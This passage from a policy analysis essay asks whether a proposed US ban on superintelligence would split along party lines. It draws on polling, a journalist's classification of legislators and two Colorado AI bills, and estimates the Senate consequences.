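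The campaign may still be partly responsible for any partisan divide. FLI's 2023 pause letter may have started to make AI restrictions seem partisan, though its most famous signatory was Musk. A ban can also become more partisan than AI regulation in general, because its sponsors associated it with the left from the start.

Even so, the ban isn't really a Democratic position yet. When the NOTUS journalist asked members whether she had classified them correctly, so many anxious Democratic aides objected to the label "critical" that she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". Democrats who don't want to look critical of AI are unlikely to campaign for prohibiting superintelligence.

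The contents of a bill may divide the parties more than the idea of a ban does. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make an AI policy partisan: how its supporters define the problem, which tools they choose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it gets attached to. In Colorado, for example, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI became a fight about racial discrimination that set civil rights and consumer groups against insurance companies, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill that paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools passed with some Republican support. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of it, and only two witnesses testified against it.

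The second bill was a pause, so a strict measure doesn't have to be partisan. Stopping a police force from buying software is obviously much easier than stopping OpenAI from building it. But the comparison suggests which parts of the Sanders and Casar bill would put Republicans off:

- **The problem.** In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but they disagreed about minimising environmental harm. Warnings about losing control should therefore divide people less than complaints about data centres.
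- **The tools.** Republican state legislators were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. A new cabinet department is a particularly large increase.
- **The people.** Legislators in both parties were willing to listen to academics about AI's ethical and social effects. A bill that Republicans associate with scientists should do better than one they associate with Sanders.

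A narrower bill with a Republican co-sponsor could avoid most of these problems, but it would still face Trump's opposition, which would probably have turned many Republicans against any serious restriction, no matter who proposed it.

If a ban did become a Democratic cause, the damage would show more in the Senate than in national polls. For example, if Republicans are about 40% of voters and their support fell from 63% to 40%, overall support would drop from 68% to about 59%, still a comfortable majority. But a Republican senator who backed a ban would then be voting against most of her party's supporters, and the ban would need several Republican votes.
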